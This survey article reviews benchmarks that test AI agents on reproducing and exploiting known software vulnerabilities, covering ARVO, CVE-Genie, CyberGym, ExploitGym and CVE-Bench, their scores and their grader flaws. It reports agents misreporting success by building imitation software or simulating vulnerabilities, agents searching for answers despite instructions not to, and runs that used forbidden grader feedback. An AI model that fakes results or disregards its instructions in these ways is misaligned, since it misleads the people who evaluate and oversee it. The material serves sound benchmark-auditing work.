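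Mei and colleagues would prefer OSS-Fuzz to save the complete build environment when it finds a bug, which would eventually make a separate ARVO unnecessary. OSS-Fuzz has already adopted ARVO's rebuilding code.

To see whether the method works elsewhere, the ARVO paper tested it on 144 randomly chosen reports from syzbot, a service that continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel. It excluded 44 of them because the affected code was in side branches that could no longer be reached from the main version of Linux. ARVO reproduced 78 of the other 100. Two failed to build, and 20 ran without crashing before time ran out, typically because the bug depended on the exact timing of several operations. Counting the excluded reports as failures would lower the success rate to 54 percent.

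The kernel has one well-maintained build system, so it was an easy test of ARVO's ability to repair builds. It mainly showed that a saved environment can't guarantee that a bug will occur if the bug also depends on timing.

Mei and colleagues also used ARVO to put many old bugs into a single version of a program, as Magma does, but without adapting patches by hand. In Ghostscript, which displays and prints documents, this worked for 45 of 177 bugs. In 63 of the failures, an easier bug crashed the program before the input reached the intended one. In another 42, the input no longer triggered the bug, and in 27, the software couldn't undo the patch cleanly. Leaving each bug in its own release avoids all three problems, but the benchmark then needs thousands of separate programs.

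ARVO contains only crash-causing bugs that a fuzzer found. It has no bugs that, for example, let the wrong person log in or see someone else's data, so an AI agent's score on ARVO is weak evidence about its ability to find such flaws.

ARVO is also open to contamination, since Mei and colleagues recommend it both for evaluating tools and as training data for machine learning. OSS-Fuzz keeps finding new bugs, so the best protection is to test a model on bugs found after its training cutoff.

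### Agents that rebuild CVEs

ARVO depends on OSS-Fuzz's standard records, but most CVEs have only a description and perhaps links to a patch or a report. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-Genie, a system that uses AI agents to reproduce vulnerabilities from this information. It collects what is public, installs the vulnerable software, demonstrates the vulnerability and writes an automatic check that the demonstration worked.

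CVE-Genie was tested on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, after the training cutoffs of the models it used, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. With up to three attempts, it reproduced 428, or 51 percent, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. If the average includes the failures, each reproduced CVE cost about $5.40. The agents had at most $5 and 45 minutes per CVE, and 198 of the failures came from exceeding one of these limits. A larger budget or newer models would probably raise the success rate.

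The 428 CVEs cover 22 programming languages and 141 types of weakness, far more variety than ARVO has. The success rate ranged from 73 percent for libraries and frameworks to 8 percent (1 of 13) for blockchain and financial software. The public reports for 231 of the reproduced CVEs contained no proof of concept. Mu and colleagues had counted such cases as failures in their first stage.

Agents also reported false successes. Some agents that couldn't install the software built a simplified imitation and demonstrated the vulnerability in that. Others installed the newest version, in which the developers had already fixed the bug, or assumed without checking that a server was running. Some of the automatic checks accepted weak evidence.

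Ullah and colleagues found these mistakes by reading the agents' logs. They then gave a list of the mistakes to "critic" agents, which review the installation, the demonstration and the automatic check. They tested the critics' effect on 15 CVEs that the full system reproduced reliably. Without the critics, genuine successes fell to eight and false successes rose by 47 percentage points, which would account for the other seven CVEs.

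The critics were better at detecting problems than at getting agents to fix them. Agents could usually correct a small omission after one round of feedback, but those that had built an imitation often still had one after five rounds. The critics also rejected some valid reproductions for not being detailed enough.

CVE-Genie's ground truth is weaker than ARVO's because it depends on the same language model, o3, both to write the check and to judge it. ARVO compares how two versions of the real program respond to the same input. Running CVE-Genie's check on the patched software as well would expose a check that always reports success.

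*NICE* (Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) limits the agents' freedom in a different way. Its agents write a recipe that specifies the exact version of every software package, which protects against build decay without storing large images. To show that an attack worked, an agent has to use a fixed set of checks, such as whether a program crashed or a user gained administrator rights, instead of defining success itself.

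With a cheap model from 2026, this approach reproduced 60 of 110 CVEs (54.5 percent) from CVE-Genie's set, at $0.73 each. The result is not directly comparable with CVE-Genie's, because Nguyen and colleagues selected only Linux software with a public proof of concept. They reviewed 12 of the successes by hand and found no false ones, but with such a small sample, the true rate of false successes could still be as high as one in five.

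False successes are much more common when the software is hard to run. In *ReproBench*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models only the CVE numbers of 30 vulnerabilities in the built-in software of internet-connected devices. This software is usually tied to particular hardware, so the agents had to find it and get it running on an ordinary computer. In 45 percent of the 450 runs, they simulated the vulnerability instead. Only 8 of the 150 combinations of model and CVE led to a real reproduction.

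Old software is also often hard to run, and CVE-Genie's results are weak evidence that agents could restore it, since they cover only recent CVEs. ARVO has had to handle almost a decade of changes. Mei and colleagues are experimenting with language models to repair failed builds, but ARVO's published results don't depend on these models.

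## CyberGym, AI agents reproducing known vulnerabilities

In June 2025 a team at UC Berkeley turned part of ARVO, a collection of bugs without tasks or scores, into CyberGym, a test for AI agents. The agent receives a program's code from just before a bug was fixed and a short description of the bug, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The best model in the first full run solved 17.9 percent of the tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 83.1 percent. An audit that November found inconsistent material in more than a fifth of the tasks.

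### The task and its 1,507 bugs

The bugs come from 188 open-source projects, mostly written in C and C++. ARVO supplied 1,368 of them, and Wang and colleagues added 139 newer ones from OSS-Fuzz, the latest from April 2025. All are bugs that a sanitizer can detect, mainly memory errors. The median project has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code, and the median bug description has 24 words.

An agent may try as many inputs on the vulnerable program as its budget allows, and it sees the sanitizer's report each time. To pass the grader, an input has to crash the vulnerable program but not the fixed one.

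One task concerns GraphicsMagick, a program for converting images. According to the description, the program doesn't check whether a certain block in an animation file is at least five bytes long. GPT-4.1 searched the code for the function that reads this block, looked at a sample file to learn the format, and made a tiny file with an empty block. Nothing happened, because the program skips empty blocks. GPT-4.1 then added one byte, and the program crashed.

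CyberGym has four levels, which differ in how much the agent is told. Nearly all published scores are for Level 1. The last column gives GPT-4.1's 2025 results.

| Level | What the agent receives besides the vulnerable code | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 3.5% |
| 1 | A description of the bug | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also the crash report from the original triggering input | 13.1% |
| 3 | Also the patch and the fixed code | 17.1% |

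At Level 3, the patch shows which lines were at fault, but GPT-4.1 still failed five times out of six, so locating the bug can't have been its only problem. It also had trouble building a valid file that reached the bug. At Level 1, it solved 43.5 percent of the tasks whose original triggering input was shorter than ten bytes, but no more than 6.4 percent in any group with inputs of 100 bytes or longer.

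Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the descriptions by rephrasing the developers' notes on each fix. They first used the same model to discard notes that were too vague or covered several fixes. They also reran the original triggering inputs on both versions and removed duplicates. Two of them checked 300 cases by hand. Of the 150 that the filter had kept, six descriptions lacked the information needed to locate the bug, which makes the filter about 96 percent precise. They checked whether each description was informative, but not whether it described the bug that caused the crash.

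### From 18 to 83 percent

The first experiments compared eleven models in an agent program called OpenHands, with a limit of 100 steps per task. Claude Sonnet 4 solved the most tasks, 17.9 percent, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 11.9 percent and GPT-4.1 with 9.4 percent. Three models trained specifically to repair software each solved 2 percent or less. OpenAI's o4-mini solved only 2.5 percent, partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so its score is a poor measure of how well it understood the bugs.

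Most of these runs had the models' reasoning mode switched off to save money. On a random subset of 300 tasks, turning reasoning on raised GPT-5's score from 7.7 to 22.0 percent, the highest in the study, but Claude Sonnet 4's only from 17.7 to 19.3 percent. With 300 tasks, the margin of error on the 22.0 percent score is nearly five points either way, so the order of the top two was uncertain.

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026), which draws on that document, lists a CyberGym score of 83 percent for Mythos Preview and 67 percent for the best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The security company depthfirst later noted in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that several companies were claiming more than 90 percent.

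The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported 68.7 percent for its model GLM-5.1. Tencent (2026) ran the same model in its own security system, Xuanwu Atuin, and got 84.0 percent. Outside researchers Ding and Wu (2026) measured 85.3 percent for the newer GLM-5.3 in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*.

| Model | Agent software | Known conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands | 100 steps, no reasoning mode | 17.9% |
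| GPT-5 | OpenHands | 100 steps, 300 tasks only | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's own | One attempt | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own | One attempt | 83.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | One attempt | 68.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | Xuanwu Atuin | One attempt, invalid runs repeated | 84.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | One attempt of up to four hours | 85.3% |

Differences in set-up explain some of the rise, but it is far too large for them to explain all of it. In 2025 the choice of agent software hardly affected the score. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four agent programs at about $2 per task, and the scores ranged from 7.2 to 9.4 percent. Counting every task that at least one program solved raised the total to 18.4 percent, which they took as a sign that the programs have complementary strengths. But running OpenHands four times might have produced much of the same gain, since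 four attempts give more chances than one.

depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* describes an agent with redesigned software that scored about 53 percent on CyberGym, when the best result in earlier evaluations was around 28 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 was then released and scored 50 percent, so a better model soon made up most of the difference.

Tencent credits its 15-point gain over Zhipu AI's result to how its system divides work among several agents and keeps them on the assigned bug. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't control for spending. A manager with a team of agents and an internal reviewer probably uses more computing per task than a single agent, and Tencent gives no cost for either system.

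"One attempt" can also include testing dozens of inputs, so the rules on feedback matter. Tencent first reported a score of 85.1 percent, but talks with the CyberGym team revealed that part of the run had used feedback from the grader's check on the fixed version, which agents aren't supposed to see. An agent with that feedback can keep changing its input until the hidden check passes. Tencent replaced that feedback with an internal reviewer, and the score fell by only about one point. CyberGym's leaderboard now requires the agent to choose one final input for scoring.

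### Whether the models remembered the answers

To test for contamination, Wang and colleagues split the bugs by whether they became public before or after each model's training cutoff. A model that was recalling answers should do worse on the later bugs. They included only models with more than 50 bugs made public after their cutoff, which excluded Claude Sonnet 4, the best performer on the full set.

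| Model | Solved, bugs from before the cutoff | Solved, bugs from after it | p-value (Fisher's exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | 0.77 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues concluded that contamination had no strong effect. Three of the four models did slightly better on the later bugs, which is weak evidence against such an effect.

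However, the groups are so small that the comparison can rule out little except a very strong effect. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent, a relative drop of over 40 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 142 later bugs, the test would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall only if the true rate had dropped to about 3 percent, which would mean that memory accounted for roughly two thirds of GPT-4.1's score. The comparison is nearly worthless for o4-mini, which solved four later bugs.

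Wang and colleagues also thought that a model can't simply retrieve the chain of reasoning needed to reproduce a bug, because nobody publishes it. This argument still has some force, although a model that has memorized the patch can use it to work out where to look. They also took the low scores as a sign that models weren't reciting memorized answers, but scores have since passed 80 percent, so that argument no longer holds.

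Their test can't be repeated on newer models, because CyberGym's bugs end in April 2025. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) lists training cutoffs of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. All 1,507 bugs predate both cutoffs, and presumably those of later models. Newer models may also have been trained on the benchmark itself, since its makers published the descriptions, patches and crash reports together as a dataset.

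The 139 newer bugs are also not a fair comparison group. Ding and Wu found that GLM-5.3 solved 92.1 percent of them, against 84.6 percent of those from ARVO. On a simple test the gap is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.02), although bugs from the same project aren't independent. The newer bugs may be easier, or their records cleaner. If so, a model could score the same on bugs from before and after its cutoff even if memory helped it with the older ones, because the newer ones are easier to solve.

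Shi and colleagues later ran a test on CyberGym-E2E, a successor to CyberGym with newer bugs. The agent must find a bug without being given a description of it, and then repair it.

| Model | Success on bugs from before the cutoff | Success on bugs from after it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, $10 per task | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no spending limit | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.2, $10 per task | 21.7% | 13.0% |

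Again, no difference is significant. Judging by the percentages and p-values, these groups are even smaller, with about 69 later bugs for Opus 4.5 and about 46 for GPT-5.2. For Opus 4.5 without a spending limit, the result is compatible with a true drop of up to about 11 points, so memory is unlikely to explain most of its 34 percent score. For GPT-5.2, the true drop could be anywhere from zero to 19 points, which is nearly its whole score.

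Another weakness of the test is that it counts an agent as successful if it finds and repairs any bug. Most of Opus 4.5's successes under the $10 limit involved a bug other than the listed one, so remembering the listed bug would have made no difference in those cases. Counting only the listed bugs would make the comparison more sensitive to memory, but it would leave even fewer successes.

So memorization probably wasn't the main reason for the 2025 scores, and nobody can tell from CyberGym how much it contributes to the 2026 scores. To find out, someone would have to prepare a new set of several hundred bugs for each generation of models, all from after those models' cutoffs.

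Agents can also look up the answer during the test. Tencent left internet access on and told its agents not to search for known vulnerabilities. It then had AI models review every successful run, and discarded and repeated 127 runs because the agents had searched anyway. A manual check of 50 runs that the AI reviewers had passed found no more cases. Without the review, up to 127 successes, or about 8 percent of all tasks, could have come from looking up the answer. Ding and Wu mostly avoided this problem by switching off their agent's web tools.

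### Why a perfect agent would not score 100 percent

depthfirst attributed some of the remaining failures at the top of the leaderboard to descriptions that didn't match the patch, inputs that triggered a different bug, and limits in the test software, rather than to a lack of skill. It concluded that the difference between scores of 90 and 95 percent may mean little. The company gave no counts, and it had an interest in this conclusion because the same post promotes its own test.

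Ding and Wu have since audited all 1,507 tasks. For each, they took the crash report of the original triggering input as the definition of the intended bug, then compared it with the description, the patch and the two versions of the program. They found an inconsistency in 338 tasks (22.4 percent).

The most common problem, found in 205 tasks, is that the fixed version still contains a bug that fits the description, usually because the developers repaired only part of the fault. In a task on rawspeed, a library that reads camera files, the program can look for a reference pixel beyond the end of a row. The fix added a check for red and blue pixels but not for green ones. GLM-5.3's input crashed the fixed version as well, apparently through the green pixels, so the grader rejected it.

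In another 110 tasks, the description and the patch agree but concern the wrong bug. Many of these errors probably occurred because ARVO identified the wrong change as the fix, which led GPT-4.1 to describe the wrong problem. Ding and Wu traced two cases to ARVO records that were already marked as unverified.

The remaining 23 tasks have smaller faults. Fourteen have misleading descriptions, such as one that names the wrong function. The other nine have only a wrong patch, which doesn't matter at Level 1 because the agent never sees the patch.

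An agent can also pass the grader without finding the intended bug. One task concerns a memory error in the part of the text-rendering library HarfBuzz that reads certain substitution tables in fonts. GLM-5.3's input contained no such table. It crashed a different part of the program and passed because the fixed version also included an unrelated repair to that part.

Ding and Wu therefore checked which bug each of GLM-5.3's final inputs triggered. Of the 1,286 that passed, 89 triggered another bug and 10 gave too little evidence to tell. Without these 99, the score falls from 85.3 to 78.8 percent.

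| Result of the audit | Tasks | Passed the grader | Passed with the intended bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Fixed version still has a bug that fits the description | 205 | 71.7% | 61.5% |
| Description and patch concern another bug | 110 | 63.6% | 34.5% |
| Misleading description | 14 | 64.3% | 42.9% |
| Wrong patch only | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| All tasks | 1,507 | 85.3% | 78.8% |

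The grader also made the opposite mistake, rejecting inputs that triggered the intended bug. GLM-5.3 submitted 149 inputs that crashed both versions, and the grader rejected them all, though 20 had triggered the intended bug in the vulnerable version. If reproducing the intended bug were the only requirement, GLM-5.3 would have scored 80.1 percent.

It's debatable whether the stricter score is fairer. An agent at Level 1 sees only the description, so if the description is of the wrong bug, an agent that follows it does what the task asks. The stricter rule would fail the agent for the benchmark's mistake. This could explain many of the 28 wrong-bug passes among the 110 mismatched tasks, although Ding and Wu didn't examine how the agent reached its answers. It can't explain the 39 wrong-bug passes in tasks whose material was correct.

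Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. An AI model, deepseek-flash, did most of the auditing, in two separate rounds. Experts settled the 107 tasks where the rounds disagreed, and reviewers who didn't know the results rechecked 90 of the other 1,400 and overturned two. That is a decent check on the figure of 338, but the verdicts on which bug an input triggered had no such check. In 782 cases, those verdicts rest on a match in crash type and the last three function calls, a kind of fingerprint that Klees and colleagues had found could treat different bugs as the same. In nearly all the others, they rest on deepseek-flash's judgment.

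The audit doesn't establish an exact maximum score, because an inconsistent task isn't necessarily impossible. GLM-5.3 passed 234 of the 338 inconsistent tasks. An agent that matched that result and solved every sound task would score 93 percent, which is close to the highest scores now claimed. An agent may be able to solve some of the inconsistent tasks by ignoring the description or happening on the right one of several bugs, but that kind of skill doesn't carry over to other programs.

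The top published scores are also too close together to rank the systems. Mythos Preview, Tencent's system and GLM-5.3 are within 2.2 points of each other. The number of tasks alone gives each score a margin of error of almost two points either way, and correcting for wrong bugs changed the score by 6.6 points for the one model anyone has checked.

### Faulty patches and zero-days

CyberGym counts an input that crashes the fixed version of a program as a failure, but such an input can reveal a new vulnerability. The agents in the 2025 experiments produced 759 of these inputs across 60 projects. Wang and colleagues ran them on the newest version of each program, and 35 still caused a crash. After removing duplicates, they had nine zero-days, which had been in the software for an average of 969 days.

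They also found 18 patches that hadn't fully fixed the bug, and replaced the fixed versions in those tasks with later ones. Even after this correction, Ding and Wu counted 178 tasks with partial fixes in their audit. The much higher count isn't surprising, because Wang and colleagues could find a faulty patch only if an agent happened to crash the fixed version, and their agents solved few tasks. Ding and Wu read the code instead, so their count includes faults that nobody has triggered. It also depends on whether two similar mistakes in neighbouring code count as one bug or two.

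The CyberGym paper reports its discoveries inconsistently. Its introduction gives 10 zero-days and 17 faulty patches from the benchmark runs, but the detailed section gives 9 and 18. The second pair is probably right, because the paper's total is 34 zero-days and 25 of those came from a separate search, in which agents looked for any bug in the newest versions of 431 projects. When the paper appeared, developers had patched ten of the 34, and four had received CVE numbers.

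In that search, GPT-5 found 22 zero-days and GPT-4.1 found 7, with four in common. Because GPT-5 with reasoning had also done better on CyberGym, Wang and colleagues called the benchmark a reliable proxy for real-world ability. This is weak evidence, since two rankings of two models would agree half the time by chance. Interest has nevertheless shifted toward such searches, including at Anthropic, as scores on known bugs have neared the maximum.

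### CyberGym-E2E and ExploitGym

Much the same Berkeley group built CyberGym-E2E, which has 920 bugs from 139 projects. Agents receive no description of the bug, so a wrong description can't mislead them. They have to find a bug, write an input that triggers it, and repair the code. The grader checks that the input crashes the original program but not the repaired one, and that the repaired program still passes its developers' tests. Experts reviewed these tests and rejected about a quarter of the candidate tasks. A further check runs the listed bug's original triggering input to see whether the agent repaired that bug too, but the result doesn't affect success.

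In an easier version, the agent receives the triggering input and only has to repair the code. The table gives results for models from early 2026. The agents had 90 minutes per task and, except in the last row, a $10 limit.

| Model | Repair only | Triggered any bug | Triggered and repaired any bug | Also repaired the listed bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
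| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Finding a bug was the main obstacle, since all the models could repair most bugs once they had an input that triggered them. However, the grader accepted a few repairs that stopped the crash where the sanitizer reported it but left the underlying mistake in place.

Scores on this test are hard to interpret without knowing the agent's budget. Removing the $10 limit raised Opus 4.6 from 37.9 to 62.6 percent, a bigger gap than the one between most of the models. Shi and colleagues also gave the earlier Opus 4.5 a second attempt at its failed tasks, with a summary of what had gone wrong, and its score rose from 34.1 to 41.2 percent.

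The ranking also depends on which bugs count. GPT-5.4 is 22 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro when any bug counts, but less than two points ahead when only the listed bugs do. Accepting any bug is realistic, because a security team would want to know about whatever an agent finds. But it makes the ground truth less useful, because an agent can pass by finding the easiest bug in the program. With 920 tasks in 139 projects, one old bug that survived through many versions might pass several tasks. The last column still measures the share of known bugs that an agent found, and the best result there is only about a quarter.

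A second successor, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026), tests whether agents can turn a known bug into an attack. The benchmark has 898 vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, many of them from CyberGym, 185 in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the bug, which is what CyberGym asks agents to produce, and must find a way to run code without permission. To prove it has succeeded, the agent must retrieve a secret value that only such code can read. A second AI agent then checks that the attack used the intended bug.

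The table gives the number of successes within two hours, with the models' safeguards and the programs' standard defences switched off.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 (17.5%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 (13.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 (6.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 (1.7%) |
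| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 (1.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 (0.8%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 (0.4%) |

With the standard defences on, the success rates fell substantially but not to zero. The test separates models whose CyberGym scores had begun to converge. Mythos Preview solved about a quarter more CyberGym tasks than Opus 4.6, but over ten times as many on this test. Opus 4.7's score is harder to interpret because it ended its attempts after 14 minutes on average, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Like o4-mini in 2025, it may have stopped well short of what it could do.

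ExploitGym uses disclosed bugs, so it's also open to contamination. Some of the kernel bugs come from a Google programme that publishes working attacks with detailed explanations. The reviewing agent is supposed to reject an attack that merely repeats a published one. It works from a record of the tested agent's actions, so it can detect an agent copying a file from the internet, but it would find it much harder to recognise an attack that the model remembered from training.

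## CVE-Bench, web application CVEs and a corrected grader

CyberGym's bugs are mostly memory errors, which a sanitizer can detect. Web applications tend to have other flaws, such as one that lets a stranger log in as the administrator. Sanitizers don't detect when someone exploits these flaws, so a benchmark for them needs its own checks for each application. CVE-Bench, released by University of Illinois researchers in March 2025, has such checks for 40 critical vulnerabilities. Some of them accepted failed attacks, and correcting one type of check lowered agents' scores by up to 32.5 percentage points.

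### GPT-4 and fifteen known vulnerabilities

Some of the same researchers had run a smaller test a year earlier, described in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). They collected 15 known vulnerabilities in open-source software, 14 of them from the CVE catalogue. They gave a GPT-4 agent five attempts at each and judged by hand whether an attack had worked.

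The agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87 percent) when it could read the CVE description, and one (7 percent) when it could not. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none even with the description.

Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. Their other results only partly support this. Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in five cases but exploited only one of them. If finding the flaw had been the only obstacle, it should have exploited about four. The descriptions therefore probably helped with exploiting flaws as well as finding them, though five cases is a very small sample.

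Eleven of the vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's November 2023 training cutoff. GPT-4 exploited nine of these and all four older ones, so it didn't need to have seen a vulnerability in training. But the agent could search the web, so it could have found public write-ups of the newer vulnerabilities during the test.

### Forty applications and eight ways to succeed

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. All are in free, open-source web applications and have a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. Twelve involve content management systems such as WordPress, and seven involve AI software.

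Each application runs in containers, along with its database if it has one. The researchers attacked each application themselves to prove that the vulnerability was real. Setting up and attacking one application took 5 to 24 hours, so the whole set would have taken 200 to 960 hours.

The benchmark gives the agent the short public description of the vulnerability in its "one-day" setting but not in its "zero-day" setting. These names describe only what the agent is told, since all 40 vulnerabilities were already public.

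An agent can attack a web application in many ways, so the grader checks the result instead of the method. Any one of eight outcomes counts as success, such as making the site stop responding, obtaining the contents of a secret database table, or logging in as the administrator.

The grader doesn't check which vulnerability the agent used. In one task on a payroll system, an agent received a description of one flaw but passed by exploiting an easier one in the login form. The break-in was real, but it doesn't show whether the agent could exploit the listed CVE.

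The first experiments used GPT-4o in three agent programs, with 30 steps per attempt and five attempts per task. The preprint's introduction gives a best score of 13 percent with descriptions, but its results section gives 25 percent with descriptions and 13 percent without. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the original results as 12.5 percent with descriptions and 10 percent without, or five and four of the 40 tasks.

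By these figures, the descriptions helped with only one more task, compared with 12 more in the 2024 test. But according to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, too little exploration caused 67.5 to 80 percent of failures without a description and 37.5 to 55 percent with one. So the descriptions made the search easier, but the agents then usually failed for other reasons.

### Failed attacks that passed

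The researchers' own attacks proved that the vulnerabilities existed and could show that the grader recognised a successful attack, but not that it rejected a failed one. CyberGym partly tests for this by running each input on a patched version of the program, but CVE-Bench had no comparable check. In their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues listed the absence of shortcuts as a goal and said that an expert had vetted every task.

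*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, later described two main flaws. One was that, for one type of database attack, the grader searched the database's log for a certain command. The command could appear there even if the database had received it in a query but never run it. This flaw affected nine tasks. Version 2.0 instead requires the agent to extract specific data from the database.

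The other flaw affected three tasks in which the agent had to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked whether the server had received a request but not whether the application had sent it. The researchers became suspicious when a GPT-4o agent kept succeeding at a task that should have been difficult for it. In version 2.0, the server accepts requests only from the application.

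Zhu and colleagues report that scores fell by up to 32.5 points after the first correction and up to 10 points after the second. Fan and colleagues give approximate best scores before and after each one, for five attempts with descriptions:

| Check corrected | Best score before | Best score after |
|---|---|---|
| Database attack | about 57.5% | about 12.5% |
| Request to the forbidden server | about 22.5% | about 12.5% |

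The first row can't be right if 32.5 points was the largest drop, because an agent that fell from 57.5 percent to 12.5 or lower lost at least 45 points. A 32.5-point drop is also hard to explain, because the nine affected tasks account for only 22.5 points if the scores cover all 40 tasks. Random differences between runs, or other changes made at the same time, may explain the rest.

The size of the error is therefore uncertain, but it was clearly large. If no agent scored above 12.5 percent after the database correction, the agent that lost 32.5 points had scored at most 45 percent before it, and so lost at least seven in ten of its earlier successes.

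### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The researchers found these flaws while applying the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). Zhu, Jin and colleagues based the checklist on earlier reports of errors, 17 popular benchmarks, and their own experience. It has two main requirements. *Task validity* means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. *Outcome validity* means the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

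The flawed database check violated outcome validity because it counted an attack as successful when the agent hadn't completed it. The unprotected server violated task validity because an agent could reach the required result without using the skill being tested.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten other benchmarks for AI agents. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, because the correct response in those tasks was to leave the bookings unchanged.

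Errors can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld tests whether agents can use a computer, and some of its tasks rely on live websites. Changes to those websites had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks, which lowered a leading agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points. This resembles build decay, except that the program still ran and the websites had changed.

CVE-Bench's creators helped write the checklist, so this was partly an audit of their own work. They had little reason to exaggerate the benchmark's faults, but they may have missed some.

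### What versions 2.0 and 2.1 changed

Version 2.0 also fixed two tasks that counted a failed login as a success and another that let anyone open the administrator's page. It generates new secret values when the containers start, so a model can't have learned them in training. Several tasks used the same version of one AI application, so the researchers restricted each copy to prevent an agent from solving them all at once. They also pinned package versions to make the containers easier to rebuild.

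Steel.dev dates CVE-Bench version 2.1 to January 2026. In this version, uploading a file to the server no longer counts as a success, and the agent must run code there instead. According to Starlog's summary of the release notes, uploading a file is often only a step toward running code.

Even version 2.1 had faults. In the WordPress tasks, the grader compares the application's state after the attack with a record of its initial state. Fan and colleagues found that the grader could make this record before WordPress had finished setting up its database, and could then count WordPress's own changes as a successful attack. Version 2.0 was supposed to fix timing problems of this kind, but it evidently didn't fix them all.

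The grader can also record a successful attack as a failure. The security company Penetrify reports that this could happen when an unrelated fault in the test environment made the grader itself fail.

### One name for several tests

Scores called "CVE-Bench" differ in benchmark version, settings, and number of attempts. The table shows some of them. The latest scores are for version 2.1 and come from Fan and colleagues, who tested four Chinese models and got the best results with Kimi K2.5.

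| Model and agent | Version | Description given | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best of three agents | 2025 paper | No | 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o, best of three agents | 2025 paper | Yes | 5 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0, 34 of 40 tasks | No | 1 | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, simple agent | 2.1 | No | 1 | 18.3% |
| Kimi K2.5, simple agent | 2.1 | Yes | 1 | 26.1% |
| Kimi K2.5, CyberEvolver | 2.1 | No | Up to 16 | 37.5% |
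| Kimi K2.5, CyberEvolver | 2.1 | Yes | Up to 16 | 45.0% |

CyberEvolver rewrites its agent's instructions and tools after each failed attempt. Extra attempts alone explain part of its lead. With descriptions, the simple agent solved 37.5 percent of the tasks in at least one of 16 attempts. Without descriptions, repeated attempts raised its score only from 18.3 to 20.0 percent.

OpenAI reported the 90 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI used version 1.0, which predates the corrections, and left out six tasks. The model received neither a description nor the application's source code.

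GPT-5.3-Codex's 90 percent score on 34 tasks means it passed about 31. The two main flaws affect 12 tasks. If OpenAI used the original graders unchanged, and all 12 were among the 31 and passed wrongly, about 19 real successes would remain, or 56 percent of the 34 tasks. Other faults could reduce that further, but the model may also have earned most of its passes. Only a new run on the corrected version would show how many it earned.

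The information given to the agent can affect its score as much as the benchmark version can. Wizwand's *Automated Vulnerability Exploitation on CVE-Bench zero-day vulnerabilities (test)* lists two single-attempt results for a system called AXE, 25 percent with partial information about the application and 7.5 percent without it. Fan and colleagues include only the 25 percent result in their overview of published scores, with a general warning that the settings differ.

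Even the full name can be ambiguous, because *CVE-Bench* by Wang, Liu and Xiao presents an unrelated benchmark. It uses 509 CVEs to test whether agents can repair vulnerabilities, so a higher score indicates a better defender rather than a more capable attacker, as it does on the Illinois benchmark.

### Looking up the answer during a test

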